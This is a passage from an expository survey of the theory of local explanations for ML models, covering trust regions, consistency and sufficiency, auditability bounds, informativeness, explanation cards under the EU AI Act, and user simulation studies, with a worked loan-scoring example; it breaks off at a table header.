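2. If any of these inputs has a fidelity below θ, the box fails. The next box is halfway between the failed one and the largest that has passed.
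3. If none does, the box passes. The next box is larger, and the method samples only the part that it has not yet tested.
4. After a set number of rounds, the method returns the largest box that passed.

If one year again counts as much as 10,000 of income, the largest error of the applicant's equation in a box of half-width w is w². An error limit of 0.5 points gives w = 0.71, which allows incomes within about 7,100 and years within about eight and a half months of the applicant's. The largest errors are in the four corners of the box, which random sampling can reach.

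If the method tries a box with a half-width of 1, which is too large, the error exceeds the limit of 0.5 for 15% of the inputs in the box. A sample of 20 inputs would miss all of these only about 4% of the time. In a box with a half-width of 0.75, the error exceeds the limit for only 0.6% of inputs. A sample of 20 would miss all of these 88% of the time, but the error is never more than 0.06 points over the limit.

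Dhurandhar and colleagues' guarantee allows for this. If a box breaks the limit by a margin of at least ε somewhere, the probability that it passes is at most

exp(−Q × p),

where Q is the number of sampled inputs and p is the share of the box in which fidelity is within ε of its lowest value. More samples make a wrong certificate less likely, but nobody knows p in advance. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the sampled inputs. If a model behaves strangely in a tiny part of the box, the samples may miss that part and the estimate of p will not reveal it. The result is therefore weaker than a solver's proof, but it requires only the model's outputs.

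A user who knows how fast the model's output can change can certify a small region without running the model. This region is much smaller than the true one. For the applicant's equation and an error limit of 0.5, it covers income differences of at most about 460, while the true region extends to 7,100.

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the method on two image datasets and two tabular datasets, including HELOC, a credit dataset with 23 features. LIME's trust regions were typically much wider than SHAP's. SHAP's explanations matched the model at x0 but became inaccurate a short distance away, while LIME's were less accurate at x0 but stayed above the minimum fidelity over a greater distance. For one HELOC applicant, LIME's fidelity was too low even at x0, so its explanation had no trust region, although SHAP's did. Which method has the wider trust region therefore depends on how much error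 the user accepts.

The main experiments allow a large error. With θ = 0.75, the explanation can be off by 0.25, so it could give someone a 0.60 probability when the model gives 0.35. Certifying a region at this level would not let an applicant near the threshold predict the decision.

Larger regions also let people reuse explanations. In the HELOC dataset, the trust regions of a small set of LIME explanations covered all the other applicants, which avoided about 80% of the model runs LIME would otherwise need. However, an applicant counted as covered if only the top 60% of their features lay inside the region. New explanations for people inside a region shared 85% of the original explanation's top five features on average, compared with 77% for people outside, which is a fairly small difference.

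The regions shrink quickly as features are added. In one artificial test, the model adds up its features near x0, while the explanation gives each of them a weight of 0.75 instead of 1. If a box extends a distance w from x0 in each feature, the error can reach 0.25 × w × the number of features at a corner. An error limit of 0.25 therefore allows a w of 1 for one feature, but only 0.01 for 100 features and 0.0001 for 10,000.

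### Consistency and sufficiency

A tester may have a set of real cases with their outputs and explanations but no way to create new ones. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures for this situation:

consistency at x = the probability that f(x′) = f(x), for a random x′ that receives the same explanation as x

sufficiency at x = the probability that f(x′) = f(x), for a random x′ to which x's explanation applies.

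Averaging either measure over all inputs gives a score for the whole explanation method. Suppose a model labels a photograph as savannah, and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency is computed over the other photographs with this explanation, while sufficiency is computed over every photograph that contains a zebra, even one that the model labelled as savannah because it "contains a baobab tree".

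In an experiment on census data, the model predicted that a man earned at most $50,000, and the Anchors method explained this with a three-condition rule. All 53 people in the test cases who received exactly this rule had the same prediction, so the estimated consistency was 1. Of the 1,690 people who met the conditions, 1,655 had that prediction, so the estimated sufficiency was 0.98. Sufficiency, which for such rules is the anchor's precision, is the measure that matters to a user who wants to apply the rule to someone else.

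LIME is not perfectly consistent because people with the same simplified features receive the same equation even if the model treats them differently. For example, the lender refuses only about 72% of the people in the same two bins as the refused applicant, so the consistency of their shared explanation is about 0.72. A gradient is also inconsistent unless the explanation includes the output at x0.

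SHAP's consistency is always perfect because its shares add up to the model's output minus a base value that is the same for everybody. Two people with identical shares therefore have identical outputs.

This guarantee doesn't help the refused applicant predict a colleague's score. With the reference (0, 0), the share for income is i(y + 4)/2 and the share for years is iy/2. These shares differ by 2i. Shares of 7 and 3 differ by 4, so the income must be 20,000, and the share of 3 for years then requires three years in the job. Only applicants with this record receive this explanation, so its perfect consistency gives no information about applicants with other records.

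To extend the explanation to someone else, the applicant would need sufficiency, which requires a way to decide whether "7 for income and 3 for years" applies to that person. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that this is often unclear for feature-importance methods, so they assess SHAP and LIME only for consistency.

### Explanations that nobody shares

If nobody knows how an explanation method works, a tester has to estimate its consistency from a sample. For each person in the sample, Dasgupta and colleagues' estimator finds the others with the same explanation and calculates what share of them also have the same output. If nobody else has the same explanation, the share is set to 0. The estimator then averages the shares.

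With n people in the sample, the expected squared error is at most

4/n + (the sum, over all explanations, of p × exp(−(n − 1)q))²,

where p is the share of people who receive an explanation. For consistency, q is the same as p, while for sufficiency it is the share of people to whom the explanation applies. If a method has 100 equally common explanations, a sample of 500 gives a typical error in consistency of at most 0.09. If it has 100,000, the same sample gives a bound of almost 1, which is useless for a score between 0 and 1.

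Checking is therefore practical only if many inputs share each explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explanation methods can produce the same explanations on any finite sample even though one has a consistency and sufficiency of 1 and the other has 0.5, so checking cannot always work. For example, a method could give each explanation to exactly two of infinitely many inputs, and those two could have opposite outputs. A random sample would almost certainly not include both, so a tester would not find the contradiction.

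The experiments show the same problem on a smaller scale. They used decision trees as both the model and the explanation, so the true scores were 1. For a tree with 64 leaves, and so 64 possible explanations, very few cases were enough for an accurate estimate. For a tree with 2,048 leaves, it took 4,300 cases for the estimate to reach even 0.9. On film reviews, an explanation that highlighted every word also had true scores of 1, but its estimated scores were 0 because no two reviews were the same.

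SHAP has this problem too. On the census data, its estimated consistency was 0.02, although its true consistency is 1. Rounding the shares to one decimal raised the estimate to 0.95, because many people then had the same shares. But rounded shares no longer add up exactly to the output, so the new estimate is for a coarser explanation than the one SHAP produced. Rounding also did not help on a chess dataset, where the estimate stayed at 0.

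A good score on one population may also not hold for another. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the census data into two groups with different proportions of high earners, Anchors had the highest estimated consistency in one group and SHAP in the other. A lender that tests its explanations on last year's applicants would have to retest them if it began to attract different applicants.

### Audits without access to the model

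People may have reason to distrust a company that explains its decisions to them. A company that screens job applications, for example, could choose explanations that make its decisions look fair. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines whether a group of users could detect this by pooling the decisions and explanations they received.

They treat an explanation as a pair (R, g), in which R is a region around x and g is a simple classifier that should match the model inside it. The sufficient rule for the refused applicant fits this form, with R as its limits on income and years and g as "refused". SHAP doesn't fit, because it states neither a region nor a classifier. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use three quantities:

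local loss = the probability that g(x′) ≠ f(x′), for a random x′ in R

explainability loss = the share of inputs whose local loss is at least γ

locality, λ = the probability that a random input lies in R, for the smallest region that the method gives.

The auditor chooses a threshold γ, for example 10%, that determines when an explanation is bad. The auditor then receives n random inputs with their decisions and explanations, and has to estimate what share of all explanations are bad.

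An explanation is easy to check if other people in the sample fall in the region it covers. If the lender's explanation covers incomes within 5,000 of the applicant's and years within one, about 3% of past applicants are in that region. A sample of 1,000 would include about 31 people whose decisions the auditor could compare with the explanation.

With many features, such a region is almost empty. If a model uses 20 independent features, each spread evenly over its range, a region that covers half of each range contains

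(1/2)^20 ≈ 1/1,050,000

of all inputs. Even among a million people, the auditor would expect to find only about one in any given region. A region that contained 1% of people would have to cover 79% of every feature's range, which is hardly a neighbourhood. Real features are often correlated, so actual regions may contain more people than this calculation suggests.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that every auditor needs a number of inputs that grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. For any auditor, there is a model and an explanation method for which the auditor's estimate is wrong with a probability of at least one third if

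n ≤ c0 / (m × λ^(1 − c1 × m)).

c0 and c1 are constants, and m is the larger of two small tolerances, one for the threshold γ and one for the estimated share. The result holds even if every explanation is a rule that gives the same decision throughout its region. It assumes that λ is small compared with the tolerances, an assumption Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider realistic for data with many features.

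They also give a procedure that succeeds with enough data. It divides the sample into two parts and uses the decisions in one part to check the explanations in the other. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs at most about

1/ε2² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε1²)

inputs, where ε1 is the tolerance for γ and ε2 is the tolerance for the share. Since this also grows in proportion to 1/λ, the size of the regions largely determines how hard the audit is.

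A company can therefore make its explanations harder to check by making their regions smaller. In the extreme case, R contains only x0 and g repeats the decision, so the local loss is zero and nobody else's decision can contradict the explanation.

Sometimes an explanation can be accurate only over a tiny region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three closely nested spheres, where the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. For a point on the outer sphere, either a linear explanation over a ball is wrong for at least a sixth of the inputs in that ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1 − d) of all inputs, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one in a billion.

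### What a group of users could still find out

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that in complex settings users have no way to verify that explanations "are not completely made-up". This goes further than their theorem, which is about estimating precisely how many explanations are bad. The theorem's lower bound on the number of people an audit needs also has a very small constant (c0 is 1/2,592 in the proof), so it shows how that number grows but not how large it is.

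Completely invented explanations can be easier to detect. With the 20 features above, a group of 10,000 applicants contains almost 100 million ordered pairs, and in about 95 of them one applicant lies in the other's region. If the explanations predicted neighbours' decisions no better than a coin toss, about half of these 95 pairs would contradict them. A group of far fewer than a million applicants could therefore tell that something was badly wrong.

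But the group could not tell how the errors were distributed. If 10% of the 95 cases contradicted the explanations, every explanation might be wrong for a tenth of its region, or a fifth of the explanations might be wrong for half of theirs. To tell these possibilities apart, an auditor needs several people in the same region, and the proof relies on the difficulty of finding them. With 100 independent features, even the simpler check fails, because a region that covers half of each feature's range contains only about one input in 10^30.

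A rule that is meant to have no exceptions is easier to refute, because one accepted applicant within the limits of the lender's sufficient rule would disprove it. Refusals alone could not prove the rule, however many there were. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also acknowledge that Anchors explanations can be auditable on tables with few features, where the rules often cover many people.

A successful audit would show only that the explanations match the decisions. A company could still choose accurate explanations that leave out what it wants to hide, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard a low loss as necessary for trust but not sufficient.

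### What more access would change

An auditor who can choose the inputs can test an explanation by running the model on random inputs from the explanation's region, rather than waiting for similar people to turn up. If the auditor tests 299 such inputs and the explanation is right for all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that it is wrong for less than 1% of inputs drawn the same way. The number of inputs needed doesn't depend on the number of features or the size of the region. Testing 1,000 explanations this way would take about 300,000 runs of the model, which is easy for most models that use tabular data.

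The result of such a test depends on every generated input, including those that describe people who could not exist. But the local loss depends on how common different inputs are among real people. To estimate it, the auditor also needs realistic inputs, for example from the company's records or a statistical model of its customers.

Disclosing past decisions without allowing queries would help less. In the Austrian credit case, the expert wanted a list of past scores. It could have helped the customer check an explanation only if it included people like her and showed their data, which might have compromised their privacy. A company could make these checks easier by giving many people the same explanation, such as one of 50 published rules, instead of a new equation for each person.

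An auditor with access to the model itself could use a solver to search the whole region for an exception instead of only sampling it, at least for models that solvers can handle. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see an independent auditor with more access as the only way forward, but leave open what kind of access is needed. The company could give one auditor full access without publishing its model, but users would then have to trust the auditor instead of the company.

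An auditor who can run the model still needs to know that the company uses the same model for real decisions, because the company could supply a different one that passes the audit. The auditor could check this by submitting the records of past applicants and comparing the outputs with the decisions those people received.

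## When does an explanation say anything about a complex model nearby?

Anyone who can run the lender's model can find out how far an explanation extends by testing it on other inputs. The refused applicant has only the explanation, and what it implies about a neighbour depends on what else the applicant knows about the model. Two functions of a single feature illustrate this:

f(x) = 0

h(x) = A sin²(k(x − x0))

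At x0, f and h both have value 0 and slope 0. At a distance of π/(2k) from x0, h has risen to A while f is still 0. Increasing k makes this distance arbitrarily short, and A can be any size. The output and gradient at x0 alone therefore can't rule out a large difference in output a tiny distance away.

The lender's formula could contain a wave of this kind. Suppose it were

i(y + 2) − 5 sin²(6π(y − 3)).

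The wave subtracts nothing at exactly three years in the job, five points a month later, and nothing again a month after that. The refused applicant would still score 10, and the explanations would be the same as for the original formula. The gradient would be (5, 2), the Shapley values against the reference (0, 0) would be 7 and 3, and an income of 24,000 or a fourth year in the job would secure the loan. But someone with an income of 20,000 and four years and one month in the job would score 7.2 instead of 12.2.

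No lender would choose this formula deliberately, but training can produce a model whose outputs vary just as irregularly.

### What a limit on curvature adds

The tangent plane becomes reliable if the gradient can't change too fast. Suppose that between any two inputs, the gradient changes by at most L times the distance between them. On the way from x0 to x, the slope at a distance s then differs from the slope at x0 by at most L × s. Adding up these differences along the way gives

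|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ (L/2) × (distance from x0 to x)²,

where f is the model and g is the tangent plane.

The gradient of the lender's original formula is (y + 2, i). If income changes by a and years by b, the gradient changes by (b, a), which has the same length as (a, b), so L = 1. The applicant (3, 4) differs from (2, 3) by one unit in each feature, so the squared distance is 2 and the largest possible error is 1. The actual error is also 1, because the true score is 18 and the plane gives 17. At (3, 3), the largest possible error is 0.5, but the plane makes no error.

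An applicant who knew the gradient, (5, 2), and that L = 1, but not the formula, could work out a change that is certain to succeed. Raising income by t, in tens of thousands, adds at least 5t − t²/2 points. This reaches the missing 2 points at t ≈ 0.42, so an income of 24,200 is certain to be enough. The formula with the wave has the same gradient, but its L is about 3,550, so the applicant could not find a change that is certain to add even 0.005 points.

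### Informative explanations

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extend this reasoning to other kinds of explanation. They start from F, the set of functions that the user thinks the model could be. This set might contain all linear functions, or all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. The user then learns the output at x0, followed by the explanation, which leaves two smaller sets:

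F-predict = the functions in F that have the model's output at x0

F-explain = the functions in F-predict for which the explanation is also correct.

An explanation is trivial if the two sets are equal, because it then rules out nothing. "The score is 10" is trivial for someone who already knows the score. It still has perfect consistency by Dasgupta and colleagues' measure, since everyone who receives that explanation has a score of 10. An explanation that the lender made up without looking at the model is trivial too.

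Ruling out a few functions is not enough to make an explanation useful. The gradient of a decision tree is zero everywhere except at its splits, where it doesn't exist. A gradient of zero at x0 therefore excludes only trees that split exactly there, and the remaining trees can still produce almost any pattern of decisions.

Günther and colleagues therefore compare the two sets by their Rademacher complexity, a standard measure in learning theory. *Statistical Learning Theory (2008)* explains that it is high if the functions in a set can fit random labels well. To calculate it, one draws n random inputs x1, …, xn and tosses a coin for each to give it a label σ of +1 or −1. The complexity is

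R is the average, over all draws and tosses, of the largest value of (σ1 f(x1) + … + σn f(xn))/n that any f in the set can reach.

An explanation is informative if R is lower for F-explain than for F-predict. The remaining functions are then less able to produce arbitrary outputs at random inputs, so the explanation restricts what the model can do away from x0.

Suppose n = 1 and the applicant knows only that the lender uses a decision tree of unknown depth, that scores lie between −1 and 1, and that the lender refuses anyone below 0. For a random past applicant, some tree in F-predict scores 1 and another scores −1, so one of them always matches the coin and R = 1. The lender then tells the applicant that it refuses everyone with an income of at most 20,000 and at most three years in the job. This rule covers 4.7% of past applicants. If the random applicant is one of them and the coin gives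 +1, the trees consistent with this rule can't score above 0. R therefore falls by half of 4.7%, to about 0.977, so the rule is informative.

### Results for gradients, examples, shares and rules

The table lists the main results. They all assume that the inputs have a smooth probability distribution, and most assume that outputs stay within fixed limits. Some of the positive results also require n to be large enough.

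| Explanation | Not informative if F contains | Informative if F contains |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials; all differentiable functions that stay close to a linear one | Only linear functions with limited coefficients; only functions with limited gradients and limited curvature |
| Counterfactual example | All continuous functions; trees of any depth | Only trees of limited depth; only functions that change at a limited rate, if the user also learns the output at the example |
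| Counterfactual example with a guarantee that none is closer | No such case shown | All continuous functions; trees of any depth |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth; sums of such trees, one for each feature | Only trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Only trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | No such case shown | Trees of any depth |

The negative results share one idea, which for gradients is to take the function that best fits the random labels and bend it in a tiny area around x0 until its gradient there matches the explanation. The random inputs almost certainly lie outside this area, so the function fits their labels as well as before. This works even if every function in F stays close to a straight line, as a line with tiny, steep ripples does. A model that is simple overall can therefore still have a misleading gradient.

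SHAP can also be uninformative about a deep tree near x0, even though it uses outputs from a much larger part of the input space. Apart from the average output, its values depend only on inputs that share at least one feature value with x0, and a deep tree can put each random input in a leaf so small that it contains none of those inputs. SHAP fails even for additive models built from deep trees. Each SHAP value is then exactly the feature's contribution at x0, but that contribution can be anything at other values of the feature. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues led to a similar conclusion for attributions, but this framework also covers rules and counterfactual examples.

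Limiting a tree's depth changes the result because the tree can run out of leaves. A tree with three levels of questions has at most eight leaves. One has to give the right output at x0, so at most seven remain for the random labels. If the user also knows a counterfactual example, another leaf has to give the opposite decision there, so at most six remain.

Pooling explanations doesn't remove the problem. Even if 1,000 applicants shared their gradients, somebody could still change a differentiable function near each of those 1,000 points without changing it elsewhere.

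### Is a fall in complexity the right test?

Günther and colleagues consider informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. It is not sufficient because any reduction in complexity, however small, makes an explanation informative. The gradient of the formula with the wave is informative for someone who knows that L is at most 3,550, but it guarantees the applicant almost nothing. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet measure how much information an explanation contains or identify what that information is.

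The test also depends heavily on F. A decision tree trained on 1,000 records has at most 1,000 leaves and therefore at most 999 levels. Because this limits the depth, a counterfactual example is informative, but the theorem guarantees this only if n is at least 2^999 − 1, a number with 301 digits. For a tree with three levels, n only has to be at least 7.

It is less clear that informativeness is necessary. Under the wider rule from earlier, the lender refuses 97% of people who earn at most 20,000 and have at most five years in the job. This rule is not informative if F contains trees of any depth, because the exceptions in the best-fitting tree can fall exactly on the random inputs. But the lender's model is already fixed when the next applicant arrives, so anyone who predicts a refusal for a random person covered by the rule will be right 97% of the time.

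A counterfactual example can also help without being informative. "A fourth year would be enough" concerns a single input, which a random applicant has no chance of matching exactly, so it doesn't lower the complexity, but it is still what the refused applicant wants to know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* values an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision, and by that standard the example would count as useful. The complexity measure has the advantage of not requiring a specified decision, so a negative result applies whatever the user hopes to learn about other inputs.

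The theorems support the conclusion that, without an assumption about the model, most explanations guarantee nothing about typical neighbours. The 2025 paper goes too far when it concludes that "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from current explanations without further assurances, because even Shapley values reveal the average output over the reference inputs.

### Explanations with a stated region

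The lender could supply the missing assumption by disclosing a property of the model, such as L. It could also keep the model's general properties to itself and add information about the area around x0. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if it comes with a radius r and a rate δ such that

the difference between the explanations at x and z ≤ δ × the distance between x and z

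for any two inputs x and z within r of x0. They prove that gradients with this addition are informative for all differentiable functions with limited gradients, while gradients alone are not.

For gradients, δ limits the curvature within the radius r. The refused applicant might receive the score of 10, the gradient (5, 2), r = 1 and δ = 1. The tangent plane's error within that radius is then at most 0.5 × 1² = 0.5. This meets the closeness condition for verifiability with e = 0.5, and the applicant needs no other information about the formula. For the formula with the wave, an honest lender would have to report either a very large δ or a very small r.

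A method can also choose the regions before it explains any individual prediction. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) introduces R-LOCO, which divides the inputs into regions where the features have similar importance. It then calculates feature importance within each region and bases each person's explanation on the region they belong to.

### Explanation cards

A radius and a rate would mean little to most loan applicants. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone who provides an explanation should also provide a card in plain language. The card contains the explanation, a description of where it holds and warnings against conclusions that don't follow from it.

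A 32-year-old earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her bank account. A bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, so she would reach $14,000 in two years. Her plan assumes that a higher income won't hurt, that a balance above $14,000 is as good as $14,000, and that the advice will still work when she is 34. She might also assume that the same advice works for people like her. All of these assumptions could be false even though the bank's counterfactual example is correct.

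Günther and colleagues turn these assumptions into three conditions. Let xC be the counterfactual example and t the score needed for approval.

- **Monotonicity:** the lender approves every input in a stated set that contains xC, and continues to approve it if a particular feature rises by any amount.
- **Stability of the counterfactual:** f(x) ≥ t for every x in a box around xC.
- **Stability around the input:** f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (xC − x0)) for every x in a box around x0. Everyone in this box gets a refusal now, and the same change would get each of them approved.

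A box sets a lower and an upper limit for each feature. It must extend beyond the input on both sides, but it can be unlimited in any direction.

The closest counterfactual examples for the refused applicant fail both stability conditions. An applicant with an income of 24,000 and three years in the job scores exactly 12, so any box around that point includes people the lender refuses, such as someone who earns 23,900. A rise of 4,000 is also too little for a neighbour who earns 19,900.

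An example further inside the accepted region, with an income of 30,000 and three years in the job, does better and scores 15. The example is stable because the lender approves everyone who earns more than 25,000 and has more than two years and ten months in the job. Higher values of either feature never hurt. The advice to earn 10,000 more also works for everyone with an income between 18,000 and 22,000 and between two and a half and three and a quarter years in the job. The applicant would have to earn 6,000 more than the minimum, but could tell from the card that starting again with a new employer is a bad idea.

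On the card for the formula with the wave, the box around the same example would reach only about 17 days on either side of three years in the job, at an income of 30,000. An applicant who saw this would know not to rely on the example.

Günther and colleagues prove that, for continuous functions, a counterfactual example is informative if and only if it meets at least one of the two stability conditions. Monotonicity alone is not enough. For example, "any income from 30,000 upwards, with exactly three years in the job" describes a line, and a random applicant has zero probability of falling on it.

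### The credit card and the income card

The first example uses a decision tree trained on South German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants. The tree refuses a loan to someone without savings, and the card's advice is to open a savings account and save 100 DM. According to the card, this works as long as the applicant's savings are above 100 DM and they don't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a change of job or in the number of dependants might. The card also lists the same refusal and advice for applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings.

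The card adds important information, since few people would guess that opening a checking account could spoil their application. But the age limit of 26.5 appears only in the description of similar applicants, so a 26-year-old can't tell whether the advice will still work after their next birthday.

Another card, for a tree that predicts income, shows why monotonicity needs checking. Its advice for someone with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours. The advice still holds if the person works more than 32 hours, but not if they go beyond a master's degree. Someone who assumed that more education could only help might get a doctorate and lose the favourable prediction.

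### How the provider finds the regions

Decision trees make these boxes easy to find. Each question on the path to a leaf sets a limit on one feature, such as "savings above 100 DM". Together these limits form a box in which everyone gets the same output. Günther and colleagues use DiCE to find a counterfactual example and take its leaf as the region of stability. To find the region around x0, they shift that leaf back by the suggested change and keep the part that overlaps with x0's own leaf. The resulting regions are safe but may be too small, because a neighbouring leaf can give the same decision.

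They calculate such regions only for single trees. This would also work for a random forest, because an input falls into one leaf of each tree and the forest's output is constant where all those leaves overlap. But with hundreds of trees, the overlap could be tiny. A neural network has no leaves, so the provider would need a solver like the one in VERIX. Sampling, as in the trust regions of Dhurandhar and colleagues, works for any model but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Cards for counterfactual examples are therefore easiest to produce for models that people could often read directly.

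### A card for SHAP

The SHAP card is for a doctor who wants to understand why a model classifies a patient as having heart disease. The example patient is 43, with a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. The doctor might look at a dependence plot, which shows the SHAP values for age across many patients of different ages. If the values rise with age, the doctor could conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk at 53.

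This conclusion is safe only if the model is additive. In one of Günther and colleagues' examples, the values for age rise among a patient's 50 nearest neighbours, but the model's prediction falls if that patient's age alone increases. The values for other features also change with age, which the plot for age doesn't show. The loan example is a milder case. With the reference (0, 0), a fourth year in the job adds 2 points to the refused applicant's score but only 1 to the share for years.

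Shapley values can also be locally stable, meaning that each share j stays within εj of its value at x0 throughout a region. Since the shares add up to the output minus a constant, the output stays within ε1 + … + εd of f(x0), where d is the number of features. Günther and colleagues prove that Shapley values supplemented with these limits are informative if the limits are small enough. With the reference (0, 0), and in the region where income is within 5,000 of the refused applicant's and years within one, the limits are 3 for income and 2 for years. A neighbour's score must therefore lie between 5 and 15, which doesn't settle whether they get a loan. The tangent plane is accurate to within 0.5 points in the same region.

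The provider constructs the card in four steps.

1. It finds the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data and takes the smallest box that contains them.
2. For each feature, it plots the neighbours' SHAP values and fits a curve to them.
3. It varies the feature for each neighbour, keeps the neighbour's other features fixed and records how the prediction changes.
4. It draws two dotted lines that enclose all these changes.

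The curve is a reasonable guide to the feature's effect on the prediction if the dotted lines are close together, but the doctor should not use it that way if they are far apart. For the refused applicant's neighbours in the region above, compared with past applicants, the fitted curve for years would rise by 3.5 points a year, while the true effect for someone who earns 20,000 is 2 points. With enough neighbours, the dotted lines would be 3.5 to 4.5 points apart. This is more than the 2 points the applicant lacks, so the card would show a clear warning.

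This procedure needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any model. But the dotted lines enclose the changes for the neighbours the provider tested, and the change for a new patient in the same box could fall outside them. The box can also be large. In the example card, it covers men aged 29 to 62 with cholesterol from 157 to 325 mg/dl, and a doctor might not consider them all similar.

Günther and colleagues also show when an additive description is good enough. For each feature, they measure how much its SHAP values vary among people in a region who share the same value of that feature. If this variance is at most ε on average for every feature, some additive model approximates the original in that region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. A provider could use this bound to look for a region in which the plots are meaningful.

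### What a user can do with a card

A card extends counterfactuality strongly beyond a single input, and verifiability less so. The loan card adds two rules to a counterfactual example, and Günther and colleagues compare the region around x0 to an anchor. With these rules, the applicant can work out the decision for anyone in either box and see how far a plan can deviate from the example and still succeed. Verifiability is weaker because nobody can calculate a score from the card. To make that possible, a lender could print a card with a linear equation, the limits of its region, and the largest error within them.

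The user still has to trust the card. The audit bounds of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg imply that a group of applicants can check a region only if enough of them are in it. About half of past applicants are in the loan card's box around the counterfactual example, but only about 0.5% are in its box around the refused applicant.

Günther and colleagues haven't tested whether cards prevent misunderstandings. They suggest user studies of the conclusions people draw from explanations with and without the cards. They acknowledge that the SHAP card is more technical than the loan card. A doctor using the SHAP card has to interpret a scatter plot, a fitted curve and two dotted lines for every feature.

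### Cards and the EU AI Act

Günther and colleagues argue that cards could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give deployers, such as banks and hospitals, the information they need to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. The SHAP card is meant for readers like these. European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards that providers will rely on in practice.

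Article 86 of the Act gives affected people the right to ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of a high-risk system. It covers most of the systems listed in Annex III, and applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Günther and colleagues suggest that a bank could build this explanation from a card supplied by the company that developed the system.

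An amendment in 2026 set new dates for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 13. Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III must meet them from 2 December 2027, and systems built into regulated products must do so from 2 August 2028. Günther and colleagues give these dates for providers' duties but no separate date for Article 86, so they don't establish when an applicant can first use that right.

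In their 2025 paper, Günther and colleagues go further and say they find it hard to imagine current local explanations being appropriate under the Act. The theorems alone can't establish this, because Article 86 requires the main elements of one decision, and a bank might be able to provide those without any guarantee about other applicants. The case for cards is stronger under Article 13, because a doctor or loan officer who has to use a system's output appropriately needs to know which conclusions an explanation supports.

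## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

An explanation can be accurate throughout a stated region and still not help a reader who misunderstands it or doesn't do the calculation. Researchers test whether people can use an explanation by asking them to predict the model's outputs. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed the two main tests in 2017.

In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. The refused applicant might be asked whether the lender would accept someone with an income of 30,000 and two years in the job. The equation 5i + 2y − 6 gives 13 points, so the applicant would correctly predict a loan (the lender's score is 12). Verifiability is supposed to make such predictions possible, and this task tests whether people can make them, although they can also pass by guessing well.

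In counterfactual simulation, a person starts from an input whose output they know and predicts the output after a stated change. For example, they might predict whether the refused applicant would get the loan with an income of 25,000 and only two years in the job. The equation gives a score of 10.5, and the lender does refuse the loan, with an actual score of 10.

Despite its name, this test is only loosely related to counterfactuality. To predict the effect of a stated change, people need a calculation that works for neighbouring inputs, whereas an explanation with counterfactuality supplies the change itself. Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version was closer because it asked people to edit the input until the output changed. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) replaced this task with prediction because prediction was easier to run on a large scale.

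### Why people without explanations matter

People can often predict a model's output without an explanation. Most would guess, for example, that a lending model favors applicants with higher incomes. Hase and Bansal's participants were right about 70% of the time in forward tests and 63% in counterfactual tests before they saw any explanations. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A study that tested people only with explanations could therefore report 70% accuracy even if the explanations hadn't helped.

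An explanation can also reveal the output that people are asked to predict. LIME shows the model's predicted probability for the input it explains, so people tested on that same input can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that used the same inputs for explaining and testing.

People can also predict a model's outputs from their own knowledge of the subject. If a model that classifies film reviews is usually right, someone who can tell a positive review from a negative one will predict most of its outputs without understanding how it works. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test inputs on which the model was wrong half the time.

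### Rules and equations

In an early user study, Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) tested Anchors, a method that searches for nearly sufficient rules. They reported that people given these rules predicted a model's outputs more precisely and with less effort than people given linear explanations or none. They attributed this partly to the arithmetic that linear explanations require and partly to "unclear coverage", meaning that readers can't tell which other inputs a linear explanation applies to. For example, LIME's explanation for a review containing "not bad" may give "not" a positive weight, which a reader could easily apply to another review where "not" has no such effect.

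However, precision counted only the cases people felt able to predict. Someone who knows that the lender refuses everyone with at most 20,000 and at most three years could achieve perfect precision by predicting refusal for the 4.7% of past applicants this rule covers and making no prediction for the rest.

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students had to answer every question, and they gave 2,166 answers in total. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000.

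In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output for an altered input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. Apart from practice and chance, any improvement should come from the explanations.

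Besides LIME and Anchors, Hase and Bansal tested two methods of their own. The prototype method classifies an input by the stored example it most resembles and shows that example. The decision boundary method shows a counterfactual example and the steps that lead to it. A fifth group saw all four kinds of explanation together. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, grouped by data and then by test.

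| Explanation | Film reviews | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
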